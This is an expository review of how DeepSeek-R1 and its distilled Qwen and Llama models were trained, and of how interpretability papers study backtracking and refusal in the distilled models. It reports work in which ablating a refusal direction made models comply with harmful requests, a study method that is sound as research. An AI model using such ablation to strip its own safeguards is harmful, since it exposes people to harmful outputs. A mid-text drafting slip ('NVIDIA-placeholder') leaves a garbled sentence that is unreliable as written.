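# Distilled R1 models as substitutes for the full DeepSeek-R1 in interpretability research

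## How DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions were made

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers a question. In this working it often backtracks and verifies itself, which ordinary chat models rarely do. Backtracking means dropping the current line of reasoning and trying another, often after the word "Wait". Self-verification means checking an intermediate or final result before going on.

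Many researchers want to know what happens inside the model at those moments. They do white-box research, which means reading or changing a model's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of relying only on its outputs. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, and most white-box work on "R1" has used much smaller distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text from R1's development. How far a finding in these models holds for the full R1 depends first on how DeepSeek made R1 and the distilled models.

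The developers wrote two versions of their account. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the shorter one, published in *Nature*. The longer one, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains most of the data counts and training settings.

### Training the full model

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are used for a given token. Its training data already contained reasoning text. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in it included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

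DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning (RL) directly to this base. In RL a model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded an answer for being correct and for keeping its working inside the required tags. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each answer's reward r with the rest of its group to get an "advantage" A:

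A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, the other 12 get 0, and all are correctly formatted. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning that led to it.

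The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, over 10,400 training steps. The DeepSeek team counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in its outputs and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The team interprets this as reflection emerging by itself. That may be right, but the team also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both accuracy and answer length jumped at that point, so part of the late rise may be due to the longer limit.

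R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict the next token of example texts. The team used thousands of "cold-start" examples. To make them, it sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had human annotators rewrite some in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

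When Guo and colleagues built the examples, they preferred first-person reasoning that included reflection and verification. They warn that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Anyone studying backtracking or self-verification in R1 is therefore studying behavior that RL brought out in R1-Zero and that editors then selected and polished.

Three more stages followed. The first was RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for staying in one language. The next was a second, far larger round of SFT on about 800,000 samples. The last was 1,700 steps of RL on a mix of reasoning problems and general requests. Separate reward models scored the replies to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores below come from Guo and colleagues, who call the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge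 prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model.

| Checkpoint | Starting point | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on cold-start examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

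The final RL stage barely changed the mathematics score. It mainly affected how much people, or judges standing in for them, liked the replies.

### The distilled models

DeepSeek released six smaller models on the same day as R1. It built each one from an existing model in Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family. All six are dense, meaning that the model uses every parameter to process each token.

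| Distilled model | Base model | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 |

The six base models differed in their earlier training. The two smallest Qwen models had already specialised in mathematics, and the 70B Llama had already been trained as a chat assistant. DeepSeek gave each model two to three passes of supervised fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues expected that adding reinforcement learning would raise the models' scores substantially, but they left that to others.

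A seventh model came later. DeepSeek updated R1 itself in a version called R1-0528, which NVIDIA-placeholder

DeepSeek released R1-0528-Qwen3-8B alongside R1-0528, a later version of R1 that NVIDIA (2025) dates to 28 May 2025. According to DeepSeek's model card, the team post-trained Qwen3 8B Base on chains of thought from R1-0528. That description does not mention RL, but it is less explicit than the statement about the first six distilled models. Those six were distilled from the January R1, which scores 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 91.4% for R1-0528.

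DeepSeek's argument for distillation rests on one comparison. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems, much as it had trained R1-Zero. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model with the same base scored 72.6%. The distilled model also led on the other three benchmarks, by 17 points on the coding test LiveCodeBench and by under 3 on the easier MATH problems. At this size and with this amount of RL, training a model to imitate a strong model's reasoning worked better than having it develop its own through RL. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the two 32B models reach their answers in the same way.

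Guo and colleagues also offered the distilled models to researchers as a resource for understanding the mechanisms of long reasoning. The idea of studying them in place of the full R1 therefore came partly from R1's developers.

### The same samples, different models

DeepSeek-R1 was trained with RL and also fine-tuned on the same 800,000 samples as its distilled versions. The distilled models learned, roughly, by copying R1. A common summary leaves out R1's fine-tuning and says only that it learned to reason by RL.

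About 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 fine-tuning samples are reasoning samples. DeepSeek generated several answers per question with the checkpoint from the end of the first RL stage and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. The other 200,000 or so samples cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and come partly from the data DeepSeek had used for its chat model V3. The reasoning samples therefore came from an earlier checkpoint rather than the finished R1, although they are usually described as "generated by R1".

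According to the settings that Guo and colleagues list, they ran the large SFT round on V3-Base, not Dev2. Dev3 is therefore a base model fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples, as is R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In that sense Dev3 was made the same way as the distilled models, while the full R1 also went through RL after this step.

What separates the parent from its students, then, is a shorter list than "RL against imitation":

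- The samples came from a descendant of V3-Base. When DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on them, the model was learning from its own line. Qwen and Llama were learning from a stranger.
- R1 had a final RL stage and the students did not.
- R1 is between about 10 and 450 times as large, grew from a different base, and routes tokens to experts where the students have dense layers.

The final RL stage may matter more for backtracking than the small gain on AIME suggests. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions when it built the training samples for the distilled models, so nearly every "Wait" in them appears in a solution that reached the right answer. A distilled model learns from these samples where "Wait" tends to appear, but its training never scores its own attempts and so never penalises a pointless "Wait". The final RL stage scored the full R1's attempts for another 1,700 steps.

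The gap between R1 and its distilled versions is clearer for other behaviours, such as refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that R1's final training stage used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, while no such safety training is on record for the distilled models. It is therefore riskier to generalise to R1 from a distilled model's refusals than from its algebra.

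R1 and an 8B student differ in all these ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a difference in their behavior to any one of them. They are an extreme case of a problem that *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes for open reasoning models in general. Two checkpoints may differ in supervision, reasoning style and compute budget at the same time, and a plain comparison cannot separate their effects.

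### Why laboratories choose the small models

The full R1 is hard to run mostly because of the memory it needs. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, its 671 billion parameters take up about 671GB. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, put the download at over 650GB on release day, far more than a computer with 64GB of memory can hold. A typical research server has eight graphics processors with 80GB each, or 640GB in total, which is too little for the weights alone. DeepSeek's example command spreads R1 over 16 H800 processors in two machines.

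The 8B model needs 16GB of memory at the more usual 16 bits per parameter, and fits on one processor with plenty of room for the experiment. Willison's 8-bit copy was about 8.5GB.

Once loaded, R1 needs about 4.6 times as much arithmetic per token as the distilled Llama, because it uses 37 billion parameters for each token against the Llama's 8 billion, although it has 84 times as many in total. Storing R1's activations is also practical. The distilled Llama has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, according to the model description in *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*. At two bytes per number, saving every layer's output for a 5,355-token solution, the average length in the 800,000 samples, takes about 1.4GB. R1's published configuration has 61 layers and 7,168 numbers per token, so saving the same outputs takes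 about 4.7GB. A laboratory that can afford the second server could do much of the same work on R1, but most have only the first.

### Reading and changing activations

These models are all transformers, which represent each token as a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the vector after the last layer determines the next token. Most experiments in this field read or change the residual stream.

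A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream during generation to raise or lower a behaviour. The usual recipe is a difference of means. Collect activations h from tokens where the behaviour is about to occur and from tokens where it is not, and subtract the averages:

v = mean(h before backtracking) − mean(h elsewhere)

In a toy model whose residual stream has two numbers, the activations before backtracking are (3, 4) and (5, 2), with mean (4, 3). Elsewhere they are (0, 0) and (2, −2), with mean (1, −1). The steering vector is the difference between these means, v = (3, 4), which has length 5. If a new token has activation h = (2, 1), adding v gives (5, 5) and should make backtracking more likely, while subtracting v gives (−1, −3) and should make it less likely.

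Researchers can also ablate the direction, which means removing the part of h that lies along it. Scaling v to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The part of h along u has length 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the ablated activation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

Yamaguchi and colleagues applied this method to refusal in four reasoning models, two of them distilled from R1. Ablating the refusal direction made all four comply more often with harmful requests. It also lowered their scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks, typically by 5–30% in relative terms. A direction named for one behaviour may also affect others, so researchers need to check steering results for such damage.

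A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations without changing them. Researchers train it to detect a property, such as whether an intermediate answer is correct. It is often just a weighted sum passed through a curve that turns it into a probability. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −1, the token above scores 2 − 1 = 1, which converts to a probability of about 73%. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

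A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a chosen property. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset, the d's are the learned directions, and the f's measure how strongly each direction is present. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f's, so most of them are zero for any given token. Each direction with its strength is called a feature. Researchers look at passages where a feature is strong, give it a name such as "doubt about the last step", and can then use it to steer the model. The names are interpretations, and a feature that is strong on the word "Wait" may track the word rather than the doubt.

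### What it would mean for a finding to carry over

None of these objects can be transferred directly from a student to R1. A steering vector from R1-Distill-Llama-8B has 4,096 entries, so it can't be added to R1's residual stream, which has 7,168. Layer 16 of the student's 32 also has no obvious counterpart among R1's 61. Equal sizes would not help much, because nothing in separate pretraining makes the same coordinates represent the same things. Researchers could learn a mapping between the two spaces, but they would need activations from both models, so they would still have to run R1. Transfer between a student and its own base model is much easier because they have the same shape and the student was fine-tuned from the base.

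When a paper extends a result from a distilled model to R1, the claim has to be about something other than the vector itself. It could be that R1 behaves similarly, for example that it also backtracks, in similar places and with similar success. Anyone can test this on R1's written output, without access to its weights. The training history also supports this claim best, since the distilled models learned to reproduce text from R1's line of models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a hint of such inheritance in two distilled models. They took opening sentences from the 8B Llama's reasoning about harmful requests and gave them to the 7B Qwen. For a request about identity theft, one opening led both models to comply almost every time, and a near-paraphrase led both to refuse almost every time. The models matched less closely on another opening, which scored 0.18 for compliance in one and 0.58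 in the other. The shared teacher is a plausible cause of the similarity, but they did not test R1.

A stronger claim is that R1 also has some direction in its residual stream that controls backtracking, though not necessarily the same one as in its distilled versions. To test this, researchers must run R1, compute the two means and steer with the difference between them. This may work, since the refusal recipe worked to some degree in all four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, including GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI trained with RL. But if the recipe yields a usable direction in nearly every model, finding one in R1 is weak evidence that R1 and its distilled versions work alike.

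The strongest claim is that R1 and its distilled versions use the same kind of computation to detect that a line of reasoning is failing and produce the "Wait". The way the models were trained offers little support for this. SFT compares a model's predictions with the example text, regardless of how the model arrived at them. A distilled model could learn that "Wait" tends to follow certain phrases, while R1, whose own attempts were scored during training, could have learned to tie it more closely to actual errors. The two would write much the same thing on familiar problems, but they would differ on problems where a step is wrong and nothing in its wording shows it.

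<!-- Correction: in "The distilled models", delete the stray marker "NVIDIA-placeholder" before the NVIDIA mention; it is a drafting slip. -->

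## Which model interpretability papers study and which they name

In eleven white-box papers published between March 2025 and September 2026, researchers read or changed activations in distilled R1 models, but never in the full R1. Seven of the abstracts mention distillation or name a distilled model. The other four do not, although a reader can work out the model from the main text. At least six of the papers omit the word "distilled" from a label or a sentence, and two of those six credit R1 itself with something the researchers observed only in a distilled model.

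These eleven papers on reasoning models are a small, non-random sample, so the counts can't be used to estimate rates for the field. Papers in the sample often use loose wording but rarely make a factual mistake about the model.

### Small models and broad titles

Of the distilled R1 models, ten of the eleven teams looked inside only those with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Seven teams used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the most popular choice, which is considerably weaker at mathematics than the full R1. Only Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied a larger one, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has less than 5% of R1's parameters. No team looked inside the distilled 70B Llama.

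The reasons for studying distilled models are mostly practical. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran all their experiments on a single 80GB GPU and write that a full run on models of 70B or more exceeded their budget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, chose three small distilled models for their "accessibility and tractable size". Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, say they chose the 8B Llama because it can reason and its weights are open. R1 also meets both criteria, so they presumably chose the smaller model for its size too.

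None of the eleven titles names R1 without also mentioning distillation. Two contain the word "distilled", those of the papers by Zhang, Lin and colleagues and by Baek and Tegmark (2025, *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*). Most of the others refer to a class, such as "large reasoning models" or "large language models". The usual extrapolation is therefore from a distilled model to reasoning models in general, which include R1 by implication, rather than to R1 specifically.

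How well the evidence supports such a title depends on what else the team tested. Sheng and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, how long it would reason. The probes worked on the distilled Qwen models and on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team that was trained with RL rather than distilled from R1. That makes it more plausible that the result extends to R1, though QwQ-32B is a dense model of modest size. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests Qwen3-8B alongside a distilled model for a similar reason. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has "large language models" in its subtitle but examines the internals of only one 7B model. Its abstract gives the model's exact name, so readers can see how narrow the evidence is.

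### How "Distill" drops out

Researchers often drop "Distill" first when they shorten DeepSeek's long official model names. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give the full name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in their text but label its row in the results table "DeepSeek-R1-7B". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use the full name once, shorten it to "R1-1.5B", and later discuss how "DeepSeek-R1-1.5B" answers a mathematics question. Galichin and colleagues call their model "DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B". Outside the eleven, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the label "R1 Qwen 32B" in a table of steering results.

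A specialist can understand all of these labels. R1 exists in only one size, so a name containing "7B" or "Qwen" must refer to a distilled model. Someone newer to the field could easily take "DeepSeek-R1-7B" for a smaller edition of R1, built and trained in the same way. Zhang, Lin and colleagues avoid this confusion with equally short labels. They call one distilled model "R1-Llama-8B", but they call the parent "R1-Full" and say in the title that the other models are distilled.

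Many teams feed text from R1 to the distilled models, which can add to the confusion over which model a paper studies. To find SAE features linked to reasoning, Galichin and colleagues first compared solutions written by the full R1 with reference solutions to the same problems and kept ten words that R1 used far more often. They then looked for features in the distilled 8B Llama that became active around those words. This is a sensible method, since DeepSeek trained that model on similar text. But when Galichin and colleagues move from the reflection that DeepSeek reported in R1 to "the internal reasoning process of the models", they are talking about two different systems.

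*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) comes close to claiming a result about R1 itself. The team made steering vectors for backtracking and other behaviors and tested them on three distilled models, the 1.5B and 14B Qwens and the 8B Llama. The abstract names the R1-Distill family twice, but the caption of the first figure begins "Steering on DeepSeek-R1's backtracking feature vector changes the model's behavior". In the background section, the team write that they "focus on characterizing the thinking mechanisms of DeepSeek-R1" and describe its 671 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts design. They introduce the distilled models they actually used in the next paragraph. Someone who reads only the figure and its caption could think that the team steered the full R1.

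It is also unclear which model wrote the text that Venhoff and colleagues started from. To decide which behaviors to study, they examined 100 reasoning chains "generated by DeepSeek-R1" and 100 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, but in the next sentence they describe what "the DeepSeek-R1 distills" tend to do. If the full R1 wrote the chains, then the list of behaviors came from the full model and the vectors from the distilled ones, much as in Galichin and colleagues' work. Some of this ambiguity may be left over from an earlier draft, because some passages refer to "both" distilled models and others to three. The team clearly knew the difference between R1 and its distilled versions, since their review of related work specifies that another group trained its sparse autoencoders on the 671-billion-parameter R1.

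### When the training history is wrong as well

An incorrect description of how the model was trained can change what a result seems to prove, and it is harder to spot than a missing "Distill" in a table, which is usually easy to correct.

Jia and Mu tested whether a model follows its own written reasoning. They took a problem the model had solved correctly, altered one step of the working, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue. The table shows how often three models carried the error through to a wrong answer instead of recovering the right one. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard of varied reasoning tasks.

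| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

On the two harder sets, the distilled model was much less likely to be misled. Jia and Mu call it "a reasoning-specialized RL-trained distill" and attribute the difference to "R1's RL-induced self-verification". But DeepSeek did no RL on this model. RL could have contributed only indirectly, through the 7B Qwen's training on text written by an RL-trained model.

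Other explanations are at least as good. The distilled model learned from hundreds of thousands of solutions that all reached correct answers and were written in a style that includes checking. It also started from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, while the two comparison models are general chat assistants from Google and Meta. Jia and Mu acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a model's capability from the effect of its later training, but they don't question whether that training included RL. A reader gathering evidence on whether RL teaches models to check their work could therefore count this result in favor of RL, when it is a result about supervised imitation.

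A reader of Chen and colleagues could also easily, and wrongly, conclude that the distilled models had gone through R1's RL, though the paper doesn't say so outright. They say they test their method on "reasoning models like DeepSeek R1", which have had RL on long reasoning, and in the next sentence they name the distilled models they used. Their method helped these models less than it helped older Llama models, and they suggest the "specialized chain-of-thought training" as the likely cause.

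*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) names the exact checkpoint it studies, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but its abstract calls backtracking "an emergent behavior elicited by reasoning fine-tuning". "Emergent" suits R1-Zero, which began to backtrack under RL without any examples to copy. Backtracking in the distilled Llama needs less explanation because its fine-tuning data included examples of it.

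The clearest factual errors are in a paper about adapting a model to new tasks, not about interpretability. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) describes "DeepSeek-R1-8B" as a distilled model based on Qwen2.5 with 36 layers. None of DeepSeek's distilled models fits this description. The original 8B model is based on Llama and has 32 layers, and the nearest Qwen2.5 model has 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. The layer count matches the later R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but the listed vocabulary size matches Qwen2.5, so the description may combine two models. The same passage also describes R1's training as starting with RL and no supervised fine-tuning, which is true of R1-Zero but not of R1.

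At least five of the eleven papers describe the training correctly in outline, which takes only a sentence. Cheng and colleagues write that their model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, mention the 800,000 samples. In their survey of reasoning models, Hariri and colleagues add that DeepSeek did not run RL on the smaller models, a point Jia and Mu missed.

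### How authors describe the limits

Zhang, Lin and colleagues give the clearest warning, writing that their findings "may not generalize to other LRMs such as the full R1 model" (LRMs are large reasoning models). They also had some evidence that the difference matters, because they ran the full R1 on two benchmarks and measured how much reasoning improved its answers. To get answers without reasoning, they filled its thinking section with a short statement that it had finished thinking.

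On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised the accuracy of the distilled models by about 10% and that of the full R1 by about 5%. On WildBench, a collection of real users' requests, the distilled models again gained more, while the full R1 barely improved. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that R1 may already have enough knowledge to answer many general questions without reasoning through them. On MATH-500 it may also have had less room to improve. Whatever the cause, R1's smaller gains are a reason for caution with any claim about what written reasoning does inside it. However, this comparison covers only outputs, since the team examined attention and changed activations only in the three distilled models.

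Other authors describe limits that apply to R1 without naming it. Venhoff and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for models, such as QwQ, that were trained with rewards "instead of being fine-tuned on thinking models". That question is relevant to R1, although R1 had both kinds of training. Ward and colleagues write that they studied only one model and that other families and sizes need testing. Jia and Mu ask whether their pattern holds at 70B parameters and above. Readers who know how DeepSeek made R1 will see that these caveats apply to it, but many readers won't. Galichin and colleagues discuss the limits of their scoring method, of sparse autoencoders and of their comparison between models, but not whether their findings extend to other reasoning models.

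Papers that compare a distilled model with its own base model tend to name their models most precisely. Baek and Tegmark, Ward and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all made such comparisons, and all three say clearly that they studied distilled or fine-tuned models. This may be because a researcher who compares R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base has to load Llama-3.1-8B as well, and is then unlikely to forget that the distilled model is a fine-tuned Llama. Galichin and colleagues are a partial exception, since they made the same comparison but left "Distill" out of the name.

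The next table lists the distilled models whose internals each team studied, the information about them in the abstract, and a typical or revealing name for them from the text.

| Paper | Distilled models studied from the inside | Model in the abstract | Wording in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and Tegmark | Qwen 1.5B, 7B, 14B | "distilled models" | "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B" |
| Galichin and colleagues | Llama 8B | R1, as an example only | "DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B" |
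| Venhoff and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B, 14B; Llama 8B | R1-Distill family | "DeepSeek-R1's backtracking feature vector" |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | Not named | "R1-Distill-Qwen-7B" |
| Ward and colleagues | Llama 8B | Exact checkpoint | "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B" |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen 7B, 14B | Not named | "DeepSeek-R1-7B" |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B, 7B; Llama 8B | "three distilled DeepSeek R1 models" | "R1-Llama-8B" |
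| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B | Not named | "DeepSeek-R1-1.5B" |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen 7B | Exact checkpoint | "R1-Distill-Qwen-7B" |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen 7B | Exact checkpoint | "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B" |
| Jia and Mu | Qwen 7B | Exact checkpoint | "R1's RL-induced self-verification" |

### One download name, two models

Some of these short names come from outside research. Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer, lists the distilled models under the name R1. Its name for the 8B model is "deepseek-r1:8b", which leaves out "Distill" and doesn't mention Llama or Qwen.

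In May 2025 Ollama switched the name "deepseek-r1:8b" from the distilled Llama to the distilled Qwen3 model. The two differ in base model, number of layers (32 and 36) and the version of R1 they were distilled from. A paper that gives only the Ollama name could be referring to either one. The publication date doesn't settle it, because the authors may have downloaded the model months earlier. The difference is crucial for white-box work. Ward and colleagues found that their backtracking vectors worked best around layer 10 of the distilled Llama, and that layer number can't be carried over to the Qwen3 model, which has a different set of layers.

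The full name from DeepSeek's release removes this ambiguity, but it does not make two studies comparable. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 38.5% of the GSM8K problems Jia and Mu tested, while Chen and colleagues measured 85.3% on the same benchmark with worked examples in the prompt. Jia and Mu always took the model's most likely next token instead of sampling as DeepSeek recommends, which they expect lowered their scores. Researchers therefore need to report their settings as well as the checkpoint.

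### The nearest systematic audits

Nobody appears to have counted how often papers on R1 study a distilled model under the parent's name. Two reviews come close.

In a December 2025 review, Evertz and colleagues checked 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 for common mistakes in research with language models. One is the "surrogate fallacy", in which researchers test one model and draw conclusions about another. Another is "model ambiguity", in which they give too little detail for a reader to know which model they used. Each appeared in more than 20% of the papers. Treating a distilled model's activations as evidence about R1, without further argument, is an example of the surrogate fallacy. The reviewed papers predate R1's release, so none of them could have made this particular substitution, but the fallacy was already present in research outside interpretability.

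The other review covers a more recent subject, but it counts missing version names rather than wrong ones. In this scoping review of 353 medical articles, 61 of them, about 17%, did not specify the version of DeepSeek. An article that reported "DeepSeek-R1" after running the 8B Llama would count as having specified its version. To measure the substitution itself, a reviewer would have to compare the name in each paper with the checkpoint actually used.

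## Steering backtracking in the distilled models

Several teams have made distilled R1 models backtrack more or less often by changing the models' activations along a single direction. These results make it plausible that the full R1 has its own direction that controls backtracking. They are weaker evidence about whether the full model backtracks in similar places or whether the same computation determines when it does.

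### One vector for each behavior

In June 2025, Venhoff and colleagues introduced the method that later work followed. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, causal reasoning and lateral thinking. The distilled models worked through the tasks, and GPT-4o split their reasoning into passages and gave each passage one of six labels: restating the task, deduction, recalling facts, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking. GPT-4o's instructions defined backtracking as deciding to change approach.

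The team then used a difference of means to compute one candidate vector per layer for each behavior. They averaged the activations over the passages labeled with that behavior, using up to ten tokens per passage, including the one just before it began. They subtracted the average over the whole dataset and scaled the result to the length of the layer's mean activation.

To choose between the candidates, they needed to know where adding the vector would most affect what the model writes next. The direct method is activation patching: change the activation at one layer, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the output changes. That takes a separate run for every layer and every passage. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes:

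ΔL ≈ u · (∂L/∂a)

Here L is a measure of the output, a is the activation, u is the vector we add, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients at all layers and tokens, and each candidate then takes only a little arithmetic to evaluate. For the toy steering vector (3, 4) from earlier, if the gradient at one layer is (0.2, 0.1), the estimated change is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.0. If the gradient at another layer is (0.1, −0.05), the estimate is 0.1, so the first layer looks like the better place to steer.

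The estimate treats the model as linear, which works best for small changes, but these vectors are about as long as the activations. For L, Venhoff and colleagues used KL divergence, which here measures how far apart two predictions of the next token are. If one of the two is the model's own unchanged prediction, the gradient is zero at the starting point, so the method needs another reference, which their formula doesn't specify. The score also counts any change in the prediction, whether or not it makes backtracking more likely. It is therefore a rough guide to the best layer, and the steering test has to confirm the choice.

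The team ignored early layers where the vectors closely resembled the model's representations of individual tokens. For backtracking they chose these layers:

| Distilled model | Chosen layer | Layers in total | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17 | 28 | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 32 | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 29 | 48 | 60% |

The steering layer is at a similar relative depth in the two Qwen models but at a different one in the Llama model, so the choice of layer seems to depend on the base model. In R1, which has 61 layers, those depths would correspond to layer 37 or layer 23, so anyone steering R1 would have to search its layers separately.

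On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector raised the share of tokens in backtracking passages in all three models, and subtracting it lowered the share. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing had similar effects. The backtracking and uncertainty vectors pointed in moderately similar directions, which makes sense if backtracking often follows expressions of uncertainty.

The team stopped every answer at 1,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the average length of the samples that DeepSeek used to train these models, so they saw mostly the early part of long solutions and little of the backtracking that follows a long failed attempt. GPT-4o labelled both the text used to compute the vectors and the steered answers, and the team report that it sometimes missed a behavior or found one that wasn't there. If it tends to treat "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that only makes the model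 write that word would score well. The team measured how often the models backtracked but not whether their answers improved.

An independent test in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reassurance. It used vectors made by the same recipe to steer the next 512 tokens of partly finished solutions. Three language models voted on whether the steered version backtracked more than the unsteered one. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it did in 67% of cases on AIME problems and 61% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Directly raising the probability of typical backtracking words succeeded in only about 30% of cases on each, so the vector does more than promote a few keywords.

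The steering vector may still work largely by influencing word choice. Fang and colleagues also steered with an SAE feature from the model's last layer, after which the model does little except choose the next token. This worked in 69% of cases on AIME and 78% on GPQA, at least as well as the vector.

To test whether R1 has a direction that controls backtracking, researchers would have to collect R1's activations on its own reasoning, compute the difference of means at each layer, and use the resulting vectors to steer R1 on new tasks. They would also need to compare the effects with those of random vectors of the same length, which Venhoff and colleagues did not do. A positive result would still be weak evidence that R1 and the distilled models share a computation, since Fang and colleagues got success rates of 55% and 80% with the same method in Qwen3-8B.

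### A vector from the base model

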